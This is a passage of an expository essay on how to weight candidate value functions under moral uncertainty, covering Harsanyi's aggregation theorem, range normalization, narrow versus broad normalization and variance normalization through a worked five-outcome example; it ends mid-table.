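# Fixing the Weights When Aggregating Candidate Value Functions

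## Harsanyi's theorem and the weights it leaves open

An agent can know every relevant fact about its options and still be unsure how good their outcomes are. It may think that one measure of goodness is probably right but give some chance to another that ranks a different act highest. A *candidate value function* is a function that might be the right measure of how good outcomes are. The agent's *credence* in a candidate is the probability it gives to that candidate being the right one.

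One way to act on several candidate value functions at once is to multiply each by a number, its *weight*, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. The main support for this method is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that, under conditions many people find hard to reject, the candidates must be combined as a weighted sum. The theorem does not fix the weights, though, and changing them can reverse the decision.

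Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered a moral observer who ranks states of a society whose members have preferences of their own. As Mongin (1994) states the conclusion, the observer's utility is affine in the individuals' utilities, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them plus a constant. The mathematics does not depend on the individuals being people. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, replaces them with theories of moral value, and replaces the observer's ranking with a ranking of options for someone who does not know which theory is true.

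### Lotteries and arbitrary units

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery. Expected utility theory gives every outcome a number, its utility, and ranks lotteries by the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that a ranking of lotteries takes this form whenever it meets four axioms. Completeness requires the ranking to compare every pair of lotteries. Transitivity requires that if it ranks one lottery above a second and the second above a third, it ranks the first above the third. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of another lottery into both sides of a comparison does not change their order. Continuity requires that if one lottery ranks above a second and the second above a third, some mixture of the first and third ranks above the second and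 some other mixture of them ranks below it.

Suppose an agent splits its credence equally between two candidate value functions, U and V, and five outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | U | V |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 9 | 25 |
| C | 1 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 22 |
| E | 2 | 0 |

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain what numbers like the 9 for B under U mean. They take a good outcome and a bad one as endpoints. For any outcome in between, they find the chance of the good endpoint, with the bad one otherwise, that is exactly as good. On U the best outcome is A, at 10, and the worst is D, at 0, so B's 9 means that, on U, B is exactly as good as a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D. On V the endpoints are C and E, and B's 25 means that, on V, B is exactly as good as a lottery with a 25% chance of C and a 75% chance of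 E.

Whoever draws up the table chooses the numbers at the endpoints. If A were 1 and D were 0 on U, B would be 0.9, and every lottery would keep its place in the order. Multiplying a function by a positive number and adding a constant is a *positive affine transformation*, and the original and the result represent the same preferences over lotteries. So the 10 and the 20 in A's row do not mean that A is twice as good according to V as it is according to U, or even that it is better according to V.

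Only the freedom to multiply a value function can change which option is chosen. If someone adds 50 to every entry in V's column, every option's total rises by the same amount and the choice stays the same. Riedener makes the general point that only differences in value matter, not levels, as long as the credences are the same for every option. Multiplying V's column by ten makes every difference on V ten times as large relative to the differences on U. The size of a value function's unit is its *scale*, which its preferences alone do not determine.

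### The theorem and a proof

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, gives a formal statement for finitely many outcomes, which carries over to candidate value functions as follows. Let u₁, …, uₖ be the candidates, each ranking lotteries by expected value. Suppose that the agent's combined ranking of lotteries also meets the four axioms, so that some function W represents it. Suppose further that the combined ranking respects unanimity among the candidates, judged by what each expects from a lottery before anyone knows how it turns out. This is the *ex ante Pareto condition*. Then there are weights w₁, …, wₖ and a constant b such that

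W = w₁u₁ + … + wₖuₖ + b.

Stronger unanimity conditions on the combined ranking restrict the weights more. Pivato sets out the versions in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If W only has to rank two lotteries equally whenever every candidate does, a weight may have any sign, and a negative one would count a candidate's gains as losses. If W must rank one lottery at least as high as another whenever every candidate does, no weight is negative. If W must also rank it strictly higher whenever at least one candidate does and none ranks it lower, all the weights are positive.

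A condition that looks weaker requires only that W rank one lottery strictly above another whenever every candidate does. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about an AI that has to combine many people's preferences, shows how to derive Harsanyi's own condition on ties from it. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal for what such an AI should aim at.) The argument starts with two lotteries that every candidate ranks equally, and it needs some other pair on which all candidates strictly agree. In the example, A and E are such a pair, since A scores higher than E on both functions. If a tiny chance of A is mixed into the first lottery and the same chance of E into the second, every candidate ranks the first mixture strictly higher, so W does too. As that chance shrinks towards zero, continuity implies that W cannot rank the second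 original lottery above the first. Swapping A and E shows that W cannot rank the first above the second either, so W must rank the two equally.

From there the proof is linear algebra. Write the candidates as the rows of a payoff matrix, with a column for each outcome, and add a row of ones at the bottom:

```
        A    B    C    D    E
U      10    9    1    0    2
V      20   25  100   22    0
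       1    1    1    1    1
```

Subtracting one lottery from another, outcome by outcome, gives a column d of five numbers that add up to zero. Multiplying the matrix by d gives the difference in expected U, the difference in expected V, and a zero from the row of ones. So both candidates rank the two lotteries equally if and only if all three results are zero. In that case, by the condition on ties, W also ranks them equally, so the row of W's five values multiplied by d is zero too.

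Conversely, any column that the matrix turns into zeros comes from a pair of lotteries. Its positive and negative entries have totals of the same size, because the row of ones gives zero on it. Dividing the column by that size makes the positive entries one lottery and the negative entries, with their signs flipped, the other. W's row therefore also gives zero on every such column. A row with that property must be a combination of the rows of the matrix, which is the theorem. The multipliers of the U row and the V row are the weights, and the multiplier of the row of ones is b.

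In the example, the values W gives to A, C and E determine the values it gives to B and D. A lottery that gives A with probability 145/164, C with probability 12/164 and E with probability 7/164 is worth exactly 9 on U and 25 on V, the same as B. W must then rank B level with this lottery, which fixes B's value. Similarly, a lottery that gives D with probability 410/499 and A with probability 89/499 matches, on both functions, one that gives C with probability 108/499 and E with probability 391/499. This fixes D's value. Only W's values at A, C and E can be chosen freely, and the formula also has three free numbers, two weights and a constant.

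This establishes the sum without making it very intuitive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument that shows more clearly why gains add rather than, say, multiply. It compares two coin tosses involving a possible gain on U and a possible gain on V, each available without the other. On the first toss, heads brings both gains and tails brings neither. On the second, heads brings the gain on U and tails brings the gain on V. Either toss gives a 50% chance of each gain, so U and V both rank the tosses equally, and W must too. The value of both gains together, according to W, must therefore be the sum of their separate values. The argument assumes that outcomes recombine freely, so that any score on U can go with any score on V. This is harmless enough in an example with two people and a bowl of fruit, but it fails for the five outcomes above, since none scores 10 on U and 100 on V. The linear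 algebra does not need this assumption.

Anyone who rejects the sum has to give up one of the conditions, and Riedener works out which one for some natural alternatives. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and there are two outcomes: x, worth 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, and y, worth 30 on the first and 0 on the second. A cautious agent who wants to avoid doing very badly on either theory might average the square roots of the expected values. This agent ranks x above y, but ranks a coin toss between x and y above x, by about 3.9 to 2.8. This violates independence, because the toss only replaces half of the chance of x with a chance of the worse outcome y. Following the theory with the highest credence violates the Pareto condition instead. When that theory ranks two options equally and the other theory ranks one of them higher, the rule still ranks them equally.

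Riedener admits that someone who finds the cautious agent sensible may take the case in the first argument as evidence against independence. So the theorem binds only those who accept its conditions, and independence is the condition hedgers will object to. The theorem also tacitly assumes that all candidates evaluate a lottery with the same probabilities for its outcomes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows that fixed weights no longer suffice for several principals with different beliefs.

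### Unique weights and free weights

Although Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights, they can usually be worked out from the combined ranking and the table of numbers. Suppose the agent's combined ranking places B equal with a coin toss between C and E. B is worth 9 on U and 25 on V, and the toss is worth 1.5 on U and 50 on V. If U has weight 1 and V has weight r, then 9 + 25r = 1.5 + 50r, so r is 0.3. This one tie determines the ratio of the weights, which is all that matters, because doubling both weights changes no comparison.

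For this to work, the candidates must be *affinely independent*, meaning that none of them equals a weighted sum of the others plus a constant. Pivato gives an equivalent condition, Independent Prospects: for each candidate, there must be a pair of lotteries that every other candidate ranks equally but this one does not. U and V meet this condition. C and a coin toss between D and E are both worth 1 on U, but V ranks C far higher. A and a lottery of 20% C and 80% E are both worth 20 on V, but U ranks A far higher. If we add a third candidate that is the plain average of U and V, however, the weights become indeterminate, because moving half a point of weight from each of U and V to the new candidate leaves W unchanged. Such cases are rare when there are few candidates and many outcomes. The post on CEV notes that almost every finite set of functions is linearly independent.

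All of that assumes the combined ranking already exists. An agent still trying to form one doesn't get that help, for two reasons.

The weights depend on how the functions are written down. Dividing V's column by ten changes r from 0.3 to 3 for the same ranking, although no preference has changed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that one can always build the weights into the scales, so that W becomes an unweighted sum. Greaves cautions that a sum representing the combined ranking under one choice of utility functions will generally fail to represent it under another. Adding the functions with equal weights therefore picks out a ranking only once someone has chosen the scales.

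The other reason is that the theorem's conditions require a positively weighted sum but allow any positive weights. Such a sum of expected utilities is itself an expected utility, so it satisfies the four axioms. It also satisfies the Pareto condition, because a lottery that does at least as well as another on every candidate and better on some has a higher weighted sum. An agent that gives V a millionth of U's weight therefore meets the conditions, as does one that gives U a millionth of V's.

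In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin list three defects of Harsanyi's weights. The weights may be negative, which the strong Pareto condition fixes. They may not be unique, which Independent Prospects fixes. They also cannot be determined independently of the utility functions being summed, and nothing in the original theorem fixes this. To address it, d'Aspremont and Mongin consider many utility representations of the same preferences at once, under a rule that depends only on the utility numbers. They then add a fairness condition, anonymity, which requires that swapping two individuals' numbers make no difference, and this makes the weights equal.

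Anonymity sounds like impartiality when it is applied to people. Applied to U and V, it would make an outcome with 10 on U and 20 on V exactly as good as one with 20 on U and 10 on V. There is no reason to accept that until someone has shown that a point of U is worth the same as a point of V. Anonymity yields equal weights because it already assumes that the units are comparable. Peitler and Schlag (2024) also start from Harsanyi's theorem and look for axioms to fix the weights. In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, they prove that any even-handed rule must depend on the menu or on options outside it.

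### Credence times scale

The agent in the example has a credence of 50% in each function, and this fact has played no part so far. No credence appears in the conditions of the theorem or in its conclusion. It enters only when one reads the weighted sum as an expected value. Suppose one point on U is worth s(U) in some common currency of value and one point on V is worth s(V). With credences p(U) and p(V), the expected value of an outcome is

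p(U) · s(U) · U + p(V) · s(V) · V.

The weight of each function is its credence times its scale. The agent already has credences, or at least ordinary ways of arriving at them, so a method for fixing weights has to supply the scale.

It also shows how little one can infer from behavior. Suppose an agent's choices reveal a weight ratio of 0.3. The agent may have equal credence in U and V and treat a point of V as worth 0.3 points of U. It may have 75% credence in U and 25% in V and treat a point of V as worth 0.9 points of U. Or it may have 90% credence in V and 10% in U and treat a point of V as worth a thirtieth of a point of U. In all three cases, the agent ranks every lottery over A to E the same way. Any positive weights are compatible with any positive credences, given suitable scales, so an observer who sees only choices can learn the product of credence and scale but not either one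 separately.

Observing how the agent learns does not distinguish the three cases either. Suppose the agent keeps its scales fixed and sees evidence that favors U over V by a factor of three. The ratio drops from 0.3 to 0.1 in all three cases, because the size of the drop reflects the strength of the evidence and does not depend on the agent's initial credence.

Riedener proves two theorems that bear on this difficulty. The Weighted Value Theorem uses only the agent's ranking at its actual credences. It yields a single function for each theory and gives no way to divide that function into a credence and a value. Riedener treats the resulting view, which does without credences, as a genuine but less attractive option. The other theorem separates credence from value by using judgments about cases in which the theories have stipulated probabilities, such as an imagined case in which a chance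 device with known odds settled which theory is true.

Suppose one theory counts only human welfare and another counts only animal welfare. Suppose also that someone judges that, if the theories had probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, hurting a human and hurting an animal by the same amount would be equally bad. Then a unit of human welfare on the first theory is worth twice as much as a unit of animal welfare on the second. If the same person judges that, given their actual credences, hurting a human is as bad as hurting an animal twice as much, then those credences are equal.

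The derivation is sound, but it requires firm judgments about how to act under this sort of uncertainty. Riedener reports that the philosopher Brian Hedden has few such intuitions and suspects that most people have few too. An agent that is looking for weights because it does not know how to trade U against V seems to be in the same position.

### Where the example tips

With two candidate functions, the result depends only on the weight of V divided by the weight of U, which is again called r. A's total is 10 + 20r and C's is 1 + 100r. A wins when 9 is greater than 80r, which is when r is below 0.1125. C wins above that ratio, and the two tie at exactly 0.1125. D and E cannot win, because C beats D on both functions and A beats E on both.

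B never wins either, which is less obvious because nothing in the table beats it on both U and V. Compared with A, it gives up one point of U and gains five points of V, so it beats A only when r is above 0.2. But it beats C only when r is below about 0.107, so there is no ratio at which it beats both. This happens because a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C is worth 9.1 on U and 28 on V, more than B on both functions. Any agent that respects the Pareto condition must reject B if that lottery is available. Even if it isn't, a weighted sum never ranks B first, because a lottery can never score higher than its best outcome, so A or C must also beat B.

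The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options and lotteries for which no alternative scores higher on one function without scoring lower on the other. Here it is the straight line of lotteries between A and C. *A fungibility theorem*, a forum post that credits its central result to Stuart Armstrong, covers such choices without assuming that the agent already has a combined ranking. If the agent can choose among its policies at random, every policy on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of the functions with nonnegative weights. The coin toss between A and C, worth 5.5 on U and 60 on V, is on the frontier. It maximizes the weighted sum only when the ratio of the weights is 0.1125, and at that ratio it ties with A and C.

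A commenter on the post pointed out that a rule that works menu by menu may choose from the frontier every time and still need different weights for different menus. In that case, no single weighted sum describes the rule. Harsanyi's theorem excludes this case by assuming one ranking over all lotteries.

*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2026, first posted in 2025) covers an agent that respects unanimity only roughly. W may put y ahead of x by up to ε even when every candidate ranks x at least as high. This condition holds exactly when W stays within ε/2 of some sum with nonnegative weights plus a constant. A small departure from unanimity therefore keeps W close to a weighted sum, but it can still change a close decision. For example, let W be U plus a tenth of V, with a bonus of one point for B. B then scores 12.5, ahead of A at 12 and C at 11. The lottery of A,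 C and E that matches B on both functions scores 11.5, so ε is 1 and W is always within half a point of a weighted sum plus a constant. Yet W selects B, which no weights would select. The result does not help choose the weights, since rescaling the candidates leaves the same class of approximations.

An agent that has the table and equal credences, and has given no thought to scales, will probably just add the columns:

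| Outcome | U + V | U + V/10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 |
| B | 34 | 11.5 |
| C | 101 | 11 |
| D | 22 | 2.2 |
| E | 2 | 2 |

The plain sum picks C by a wide margin, but only because V was written down with larger numbers. In the last column, V's entries are divided by ten. V's preferences are unchanged and the credences are still equal, but A now wins. If a point of V counts as much as a point of U, the agent chooses A only when its credence in V is below about 10.1% with the original numbers, or below about 52.9% with V's numbers divided by ten.

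## Giving every value function the same range

Dividing V's entries by ten moved the choice from C to A, but nothing so far favors ten over any other number. *Range normalization* gives a reason for it. U's values run from 0 to 10 and V's from 0 to 100, so after the division the worst and best options lie equally far apart on both functions. By convention, the worst option then gets 0 and the best gets 1. For a set S of options, the normalized version of a function u is

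û(x) = (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u),

where the minimum and maximum are those over S. The agent multiplies each normalized function by its credence and adds the results, so the scale of a function is one divided by its range. A function that ranks all of S equally has no range to divide by, but it also favors no option, so the agent can leave it out.

With equal credences the common factor of one half makes no difference, and the totals are:

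| Option | U | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| C | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

A wins, though not by much. Going from C to A gains 0.9 of U's range and loses 0.8 of V's.

Economists call this way of adding up people's utilities *relative utilitarianism*. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) derived it from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings meets a short list of modest-looking requirements. In moral philosophy, Ted Lockhart proposed the same normalization in 2000 for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Under his Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, they treat the highest degree of rightness available in a situation as equal across theories, and do the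 same for the lowest. Lockhart's principle assumes that equal ranges are fair, whereas the economists try to derive equal ranges from weaker assumptions. Peitler and Schlag's derivation is the easiest to follow.

### Why context has to count

Peitler and Schlag start from five conditions on a rule for combining preferences, and no rule meets all five. The combined ranking must satisfy the axioms of expected utility and the strong Pareto condition. The rule must be anonymous, so that the result would stay the same if U and V traded preferences. The ranking must not depend on preferences over options outside the menu. It must also be menu-independent, which means that removing some options leaves the ranking of the others unchanged.

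The running example shows why. If the menu contains only A and C, and nothing outside it counts, the agent can use only the fact that U ranks A higher and V ranks C higher. These rankings are symmetrical, so an anonymous rule must treat A and C as tied. (Strictly, the rule must also ignore which option is called A and which C. Peitler and Schlag derive this from the other conditions, using spare options that every function ranks level with the originals.) A and D tie for the same reason, since U ranks A higher and V ranks D higher, by 22 to 20. Menu independence preserves both ties in the full menu, so C must tie with D there. But C beats D on both functions, so the Pareto condition requires C to rank strictly higher.

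D'Aspremont and Mongin's version of anonymity swapped utility numbers. The version here concerns preferences, so it contains no hidden assumption that a point of U is worth the same as a point of V.

Peitler and Schlag keep rationality, Pareto and anonymity and loosen one of the other two conditions. They call an option *comparable* to a set if, on every function, it is no worse than the set's worst option and no better than its best. When they loosen menu independence, removing an option comparable to the rest of the menu must still change nothing, but removing any other option may. The only rule left is then the sum of the functions normalized over the menu. If they instead loosen the ban on outside preferences, so that the rule need only ignore preferences over comparable outside options, the only rule left is the sum normalized over all possible options. Both theorems assume at least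 2n + 4 possible options for n functions, or eight for U and V.

The proof for the menu version relies on *polar* options, each of which is best on one function and worst on all the others. For U and V, let P be worth 10 on U and 0 on V, and let Q be worth 0 on U and 100 on V. In a menu of just P and Q, the two tie by symmetry, as A and C did. When A, B, C, D and E are added, each lies between P and Q on both functions, so they are comparable and P and Q still tie. By Harsanyi's theorem, the ranking of all seven options is a weighted sum. The tie means that 10 points of U weigh as much as 100 points of V, so V's weight is a tenth of U's. Removing P and Q doesn't change the ranking of the other five, because P and Q lie within the range of those five.

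This works even if P and Q don't exist. If a rule's ranking of the menu doesn't depend on preferences over options outside the menu, adding P and Q to those outside options can't change the ranking.

Adding D and E may break the tie between A and C. D is worse than both A and C on U, and E is worse than both on V, so neither is comparable to A or C.

### What the axioms assume

Under the comparability condition, the weights depend only on the extremes, not on how many other options there are or where they lie. Dhillon and Mertens use a weaker condition that covers only *redundant* options, which a single lottery matches on every function at once. B is redundant, because the lottery over A, C and E from the last section matches it on both U and V. An option worth 10 on U and 100 on V would be comparable but not redundant, because it matches A on U and C on V, but no lottery over the menu matches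 it on both. Peitler and Schlag show that, in their system, the weaker condition would allow other rules. One of these starts from normalized functions but gives them unequal weights, which it takes from the lottery that maximizes a certain product of scores. Their case for equal ranges therefore depends on the claim that options between the extremes should not affect the weights.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule by asking what could make the weights on normalized functions vary. Under one of their axioms, the ratio of two people's weights depends only on their preferences, so nobody can get extra weight for having unusual preferences, as a way to protect minorities. Under another, the ratio stays the same when people change how they rank redundant options. Together these axioms make each person's weight constant, which also rules out giving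 people less weight for bad taste. Anonymity then makes the weights equal. Ruling out lower weights for bad taste is easier to accept for candidate value functions than for people, because an agent that finds a function implausible can already lower its credence in that function.

*Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) gives a shorter derivation that adds one axiom to Harsanyi's. The axiom requires society to be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. Karni and Weymark measure the strength of a preference by the change in probability it corresponds to in a lottery between a person's best and worst outcomes. On this measure, going from worst to best has strength 1 for everyone, so the axiom already builds in the common scale that the theorem derives. They acknowledge this, calling it a normative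 judgment that treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they are not.

All these results give the value functions equal weights, which suits an agent only if it has equal credence in each. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows that without anonymity, the other axioms still require range-normalized functions but allow each its own fixed positive weight. An agent can use its credences as these weights. Brandl's main aim is to cover people who disagree about probabilities as well as values. With anonymity, the combined ranking uses the plain average of their probabilities and the sum of their normalized utilities. An agent with one set of probabilities and several value functions doesn't need the averaging step. To get this result, Brandl requires the ranking to follow people's preferences only over acts for which their differences in belief play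 no part. Otherwise, if two people both wanted to bet against each other because each was 90% sure of winning, the ranking would have to favor the bet even though their beliefs are incompatible.

### Options nobody would choose

Suppose the agent discovers a sixth option, F, worth −10 on U and 0 on V. Every other option is better on U and at least as good on V, so F is out of the question. But it doubles U's range from 10 to 20, which halves the value of each point of U:

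| Option | U | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| C | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.55 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| F | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

C now wins easily, and would have won with any score below −1.25 for F on U. No lottery over A to E is as bad as F on U, so F is not comparable to the old menu, and Peitler and Schlag's axioms allow the switch.

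Removing an option can do the same. Without F, E is the only option worth 0 on V. If E drops out, V runs from 20 to 100, so each point of V counts for more, and C beats A by 1.10 to 1.00. Yet the agent would never have picked E, because A is better on both functions.

*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) credits Arrow with noticing this sensitivity to dominated options in 1951, and proposes a related measure that takes each function's range over the Pareto frontier only. That makes F and E irrelevant. With two functions, however, the two ends of the frontier then always tie, because each is best on one function and worst on the other. In the example, A and C both score 1, so the measure doesn't help the agent choose between them.

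How much this matters depends on whether the agent's options include a natural worst one. Most sets of options don't, because an agent can nearly always do something terrible, and the weights then depend on which terrible acts someone listed.

### Narrow and broad normalization

*Narrow* normalization recomputes the ranges for each menu, as Lockhart proposed and as in the calculations with E and F. *Broad* normalization sets them once, using all the options the agent might face.

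When there are only two options, narrow normalization reduces to credence-weighted majority voting. Each function gives 1 to the option it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so an option's total is the combined credence of the functions that favor it, regardless of how much is at stake. A case that Peitler and Schlag borrow from Pearce illustrates the problem. Under option x, four kindergarten children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Normalized over this menu, the children's preferences favor x by four to one. They favor y once the ranges include possible outcomes in which one of the other four dies instead, because an extra toy is then a tiny part of each child's range. Peitler and Schlag use the case to argue that outside options can be relevant, but it counts equally against their own menu-based rule,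 which picks x.

Majority voting can also go in circles. Take three functions, R, S and T, with equal credence:

| Option | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When offered two options at a time, the agent picks Y over X (favored by R and T), Z over Y (favored by R and S), and X over Z (favored by S and T). *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a paper that compares several rules of this kind, uses credences of 40%, 30% and 30% to prove that every narrow method based on a statistical property of the functions can produce such a cycle, since all these methods coincide when there are two options. The paper treats the cycle as a reason to reject narrow normalization, though perhaps not a decisive one.

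*Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) gives a case that is harder to dismiss. An agent has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to get evidence that will raise its credence in one of them to 60%. If the evidence favors the first theory, the agent will choose between a bold act, worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, and a safe act, worth 4 on both. If it favors the second, the bold act's two values will be swapped. Under narrow normalization, the agent follows whichever theory is more credible, so it always chooses the bold act. But if the first theory is true, the evidence has only a 60% chance of favoring it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, while always choosing the safe act would give 4. The same holds if the second theory is true. The agent's plan is therefore worse than an available alternative on both theories,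 and we can show this without comparing values between them.

Broad normalization avoids both problems. Once the scales are fixed, every choice uses the same weighted sum, so preferences cannot be cyclic. If X, Y and Z are the only possible options, they tie when credences are equal, and with credences of 40%, 30% and 30% they score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55, regardless of which are available. In Gustafsson's case, both theories range from 1 to 5 across the two decisions, so the safe act scores 0.75 and the bold act 0.60. Broad normalization also allows a decision to matter more under one theory than under another, as when lying is a minor matter under a utilitarian theory but a grave one under a Kantian theory.

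Despite these advantages, the method requires the agent to know each function's best and worst options among all those it might ever face, and sometimes there is no best. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by total happiness, and for any outcome there is another with more. Gustafsson concludes that range normalization over all possible options fails for such theories. Using only the options in the agent's current decision tree avoids the unbounded range, but then the right choice at one point depends on options the agent can no longer reach, which Gustafsson finds implausible. This dependence would be less strange if the scale recorded a standing judgment about how the theories compare, though a single decision tree seems a poor basis for such a judgment.

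*Statistical normalization methods* takes a third approach and averages each function's range over the menus the agent might face. It weights the menus by the probabilities the agent assigned them before receiving any evidence, so that the scales do not shift as the agent learns. Gustafsson doubts that what an agent should do now can depend on its past priors. The averaging also requires knowledge that hardly anyone has. The paper accepts this because it aims to say which choices are right and leaves open how a decision-maker should find them.

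Some settings do have natural limits. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist with no production costs that sells to students and adults. With separate prices, consumer surplus (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) is $10,000 for the students and $61,250 for the adults. With a single price, it is $2,500 and $80,000. Adding the dollar amounts favors the single price. But each group's surplus has a minimum of zero, when the price is too high for anyone to buy, and a maximum, when the good is free. As a share of that range, the single price lowers the students' surplus from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the groups are equally large, this measure favors separate prices.

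Peitler and Schlag recommend the menu version for bargaining, where options that nobody would agree to should have no influence, and the broad version for policymakers, who often decide on one proposal at a time and need those decisions to be consistent. They also warn that a planner who is allowed to tailor the context to each case can justify almost any choice. An agent that acts repeatedly on the same candidate value functions is in the policymaker's position.

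### Why the range?

Even with the set of options settled, there is still a question of why the rule should equalize the range and not some other feature. Amartya Sen pointed out in 1970 that it would be just as symmetric to give the worst option 0 and make all the values add up to 1. Andrew Sepielli asked in 2013 why Lockhart did not equalize the distance between the mean and the maximum.

In the running example, these alternatives produce different winners. Over A to E, U's values add up to 22 and V's to 167, so under Sen's method a point of V is worth 22/167, or about 0.13, of a point of U. That is above the tipping point of 0.1125, so C wins. The distance from mean to maximum is 5.6 on U and 66.6 on V, so under Sepielli's method a point of V is worth about 0.08 of a point of U. That is below the tipping point, so A wins.

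A good objection to these two alternatives is that they give different scales to functions that are mirror images of each other. Suppose one function gives nine of ten options 1 and the tenth 0, while another gives those nine 0 and the tenth 1. It is hard to see why either should get a larger scale. But the distance from mean to maximum is 0.1 on the first function and 0.9 on the second, so Sepielli's alternative would give the first nine times the scale of the second. Sen's has the opposite bias. Range normalization gives both the same scale. *Statistical normalization methods* rejects the alternatives for this reason, and adds that equal ranges do give functions equal influence if one measures a function's influence by its largest departure from indifference.

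*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual arguments for normalization, which apply more widely than the axioms. Normalized utilities do not depend on the units in which people state them, they give each person something like one vote, and they remove the advantage of reporting enormous numbers. These arguments support several other normalizations just as well as they support equal ranges. The axioms do single out equal ranges, but only for someone who already agrees that the options between the extremes should not affect the normalization.

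An example from *Statistical normalization methods* makes it hard to accept giving every value function the same range. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values are limited, running from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is always wrong. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory classes every option as either permissible or forbidden, so the difference between lying and telling the truth spans its entire range. If both theories are normalized over everything possible, the lie is therefore as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one.

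Suppose the lie would save four people, and a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good. Saving the family then accounts for 4 parts in 20 billion of the utilitarian range. Even at 99% credence, this counts about fifty million times less than the absolutist theory's verdict does at 1%. Sophie must tell the truth unless her credence in absolutism is below about one in five billion.

Narrow normalization gives the sensible verdict when Sophie has only two options, as a defender of Lockhart can point out. The theory with 99% credence wins, and she lies. But the verdict reverses if she also has a third option that would kill a million people, even though neither theory recommends it. The family then accounts for only four millionths of the utilitarian range, so Sophie must tell the truth, which is the same problem that option F raised.

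Averaging the range over the menus Sophie might face can do better. If almost every menu includes some lie and the average menu puts ten lives at stake, saving four people is worth 0.4 on the utilitarian theory, and the 1% credence in absolutism cannot outweigh that. But even a one-in-a-million chance of a menu with the full 20 billion lives at stake would add 20,000 lives to the average, and the lie would again be forbidden.

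One could also question whether theories should have equal influence. The objection is that a theory, unlike a person, can't be treated unfairly, and that if a decision is momentous according to a theory, the agent should represent it that way. On this view, the absolutist theory's influence over Sophie might even be justified. But to show that, we would need to know how bad a lie is on the absolutist theory compared with a death on the utilitarian one, and we can't learn this from the ranges of the two functions.

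## Giving every value function the same variance

Range normalization ignores where the options between the best and the worst lie, which is why an absolutist theory could outweigh a far more credible one in Sophie's case. In *Statistical normalization methods* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord recommend a scale that depends on every option. *Variance normalization* divides each function by its standard deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their mean. If n options count equally, the standard deviation of u is

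σ(u) = √( Σ (u(x) − ū)² / n ),

where ū is the mean of u and the sum runs over the options. The variance is the square of this number, so functions with equal standard deviations also have equal variances. As before, the agent multiplies each rescaled function by its credence and adds the results.

Over A to E, U has a mean of 4.4 and a standard deviation of about 4.22, and V has a mean of 33.4 and a standard deviation of about 34.4. The table below also subtracts the means, which changes no choice. Each entry is then the number of standard deviations by which an option lies above or below the mean:

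| Option | U | V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.33 | −0.39 | 0.94 |
| B | 1.09 | −0.24 | 0.85 |
| C | −0.80 | 1.93 | 1.13 |
| D | −1.04 | −0.33 | −1.37 |
| E | −0.57 | −0.97 | −1.54 |

C wins, whereas A won under range normalization. A point of V now counts for about 0.123 of a point of U, up from 0.1, which puts it above the 0.1125 at which C overtakes A. V's relative weight rises because V varies less, relative to its range, than U does. Four of V's five values lie in the bottom quarter of its range, while U's values sit near both ends.

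Two other measures of spread come up in the arguments for variance. The *mean absolute difference* is the average gap between two options drawn at random. The *mean absolute deviation from the median* is the average distance between an option's value and the middle value. Here is how the measures compare for three functions over ten options, all of which run from 0 to 1:

| Values of the ten options | Standard deviation | Mean difference | Median deviation |
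|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 0, five at 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One at 0, eight at 0.5, one at 1 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| One at 0, nine at 1 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

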